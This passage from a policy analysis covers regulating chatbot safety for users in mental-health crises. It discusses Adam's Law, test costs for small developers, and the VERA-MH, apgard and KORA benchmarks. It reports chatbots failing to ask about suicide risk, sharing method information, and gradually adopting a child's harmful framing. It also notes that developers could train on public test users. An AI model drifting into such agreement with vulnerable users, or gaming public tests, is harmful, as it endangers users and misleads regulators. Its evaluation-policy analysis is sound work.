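Expected harm can include refusals by adding a term for each category, equal to the number of harmless conversations × the refusal rate × the average harm of a refusal. The other designs need a separate limit on refusals, or at least a duty to publish refusal rates beside the failure rates.

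### Small developers

Business groups opposed Adam's Law partly because of its cost. The American Innovators Network objected that the law would burden startups disproportionately, according to the California Assembly. The final text exempts operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from audits until 2032. This exemption probably covers many of the world's companion apps, which number more than 100 by one estimate the California Legislature cited.

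Running the tests needn't be expensive. One automated suicide test costs about $220 per chatbot. If tests for 16 conditions each cost the same, a full set would cost about $3,500 per version. A small company may struggle more to respond to a bad result. If it built its app on another company's model, it often can't retrain that model, though it can rewrite the system prompt, add a filter or switch to a safer model. According to KORA, most product builders also lack the internal teams that large laboratories have for attacking their own systems.

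A fairer arrangement would require the model's developer to test and explain it, and ask a small operator only to check that its own changes haven't made the model less safe. Exempting small operators entirely would be harder to defend because, although an app with few users does less total harm, each user is as exposed as they would be on ChatGPT.

### Tests that a regulator could use now

The most developed public test covers only suicide. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe an automated system built mainly at Spring Health, a mental health care company. It works in three steps:

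1. One language model plays 100 invented users, of whom 90 have some suicide risk and ten have none. Each user has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns.
2. Another model judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. They cover whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and keeps to the proper limits of an AI.
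3. The system reports how often the chatbot followed best practice, fell somewhat short or risked serious harm on each of those five points.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version against the opinions of six clinicians, with each of 90 conversations rated by three of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the main judging model's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. This is good agreement on a difficult subject, although all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the scoring guide. The judging models also missed between 15% and 23% of what the clinicians rated as potentially very harmful.

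The results depend heavily on which of the five points a regulator picks. In 53% of the clinicians' ratings, the chatbot risked serious harm by failing to ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. It shared information about suicide methods in only 4%. The same conversations would therefore breach a 20% ceiling on the first point but fall well below it on the second. Belli and colleagues deliberately avoid a single overall score, but a law with a pass mark would need one, or a separate mark for each point.

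*VERA-MH* has other limits. The invented users are public and don't change, so a developer could train its model to handle them. They reflect mainly American lives and speak only English, and the version that clinicians checked included no one under 18. The test also doesn't assess pop-ups and other protections outside the chatbot's text. Only ten of the users are at no risk, which is too few to measure much about over-refusal. Bentley and colleagues warn that nobody should treat the test as "a comprehensive certification".

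Independence is a further concern, because Spring Health sells mental health products. It reports that its own AI scored 82 out of 100 on the test and that the score improved after the company changed its protocols. The improvement may well be real, since the test is meant to find weaknesses, but a regulator should still run the test itself, with invented users that developers haven't seen. MLCommons already does something similar. Its *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 kept private for the official test.

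A regulator that wanted to test several categories at once would have to use tests about children. apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* presents one that reports separate results for suicide, self-injury, disordered eating and psychosocial distress. The team consulted 24 clinicians and youth safety experts and ran 1,380 scenarios across 18 models. In many failures, the chatbot began with a caring, cautious reply, then gradually accepted the child's view of the problem. Telling the chatbot that the user was a child helped in every category, but self-injury remained the hardest.

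The apgard categories don't include addiction, mania or psychosis. No young people checked whether the simulated children sounded real, and a single language model scored each chatbot. If the total was 1,380 scenarios across all models and both versions of the prompt, each model faced about ten per category in each version, which is far too few to measure a gap.

KORA, another youth test, would not show this gap because its *Risk taxonomy* puts self-harm and eating disorders into one category. If half the test conversations were about each, Model A's 6% and 50% would appear as a single rate of 28%. KORA also tests finished apps, which is valuable because children use apps rather than bare models. But KORA's *Overview* specifies only four conversations for each risk, and an app that failed in 20% of conversations would pass all four about 41% of the time.

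Most of these conversations are also too short. Morrin notes that multi-turn tests often stop after five turns, whereas harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. KORA's *we evaluated the ai apps kids use* acknowledges that its own tests have the same weakness. Delusions and dependence tend to build up slowly, so short tests probably overstate chatbots' safety more on those harms than on explicit requests for dangerous information.

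The weakest category depends on the test. In *Between Help and Harm*, self-harm was the weakest, and most models did best on anxiety and on substance abuse or withdrawal. A regulator enforcing a maximum gap between categories would order developers to work on self-harm if it used that test, but would order most of them to work on eating disorders or substance use if it used the prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. No available test covers the main conditions with equally difficult conversations, one scoring scale and enough clinical checking to support a penalty for the gap itself.

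A minimum standard needs only one good test per condition, so a regulator could introduce it one condition at a time. *VERA-MH* is the closest to ready, so the first standard would probably cover suicide. Alone, that would give developers another reason to focus on a risk they already protect users from relatively well. To counter this, the regulator could immediately require developers to publish results for the other conditions and explain any failure rate that is high on several tests, while clinicians build better tests. Building them need not take long. Spring Health released the first code for *VERA-MH* in October 2025, and by May 2026 it had taken public comments and expanded the test from ten invented users to 100.
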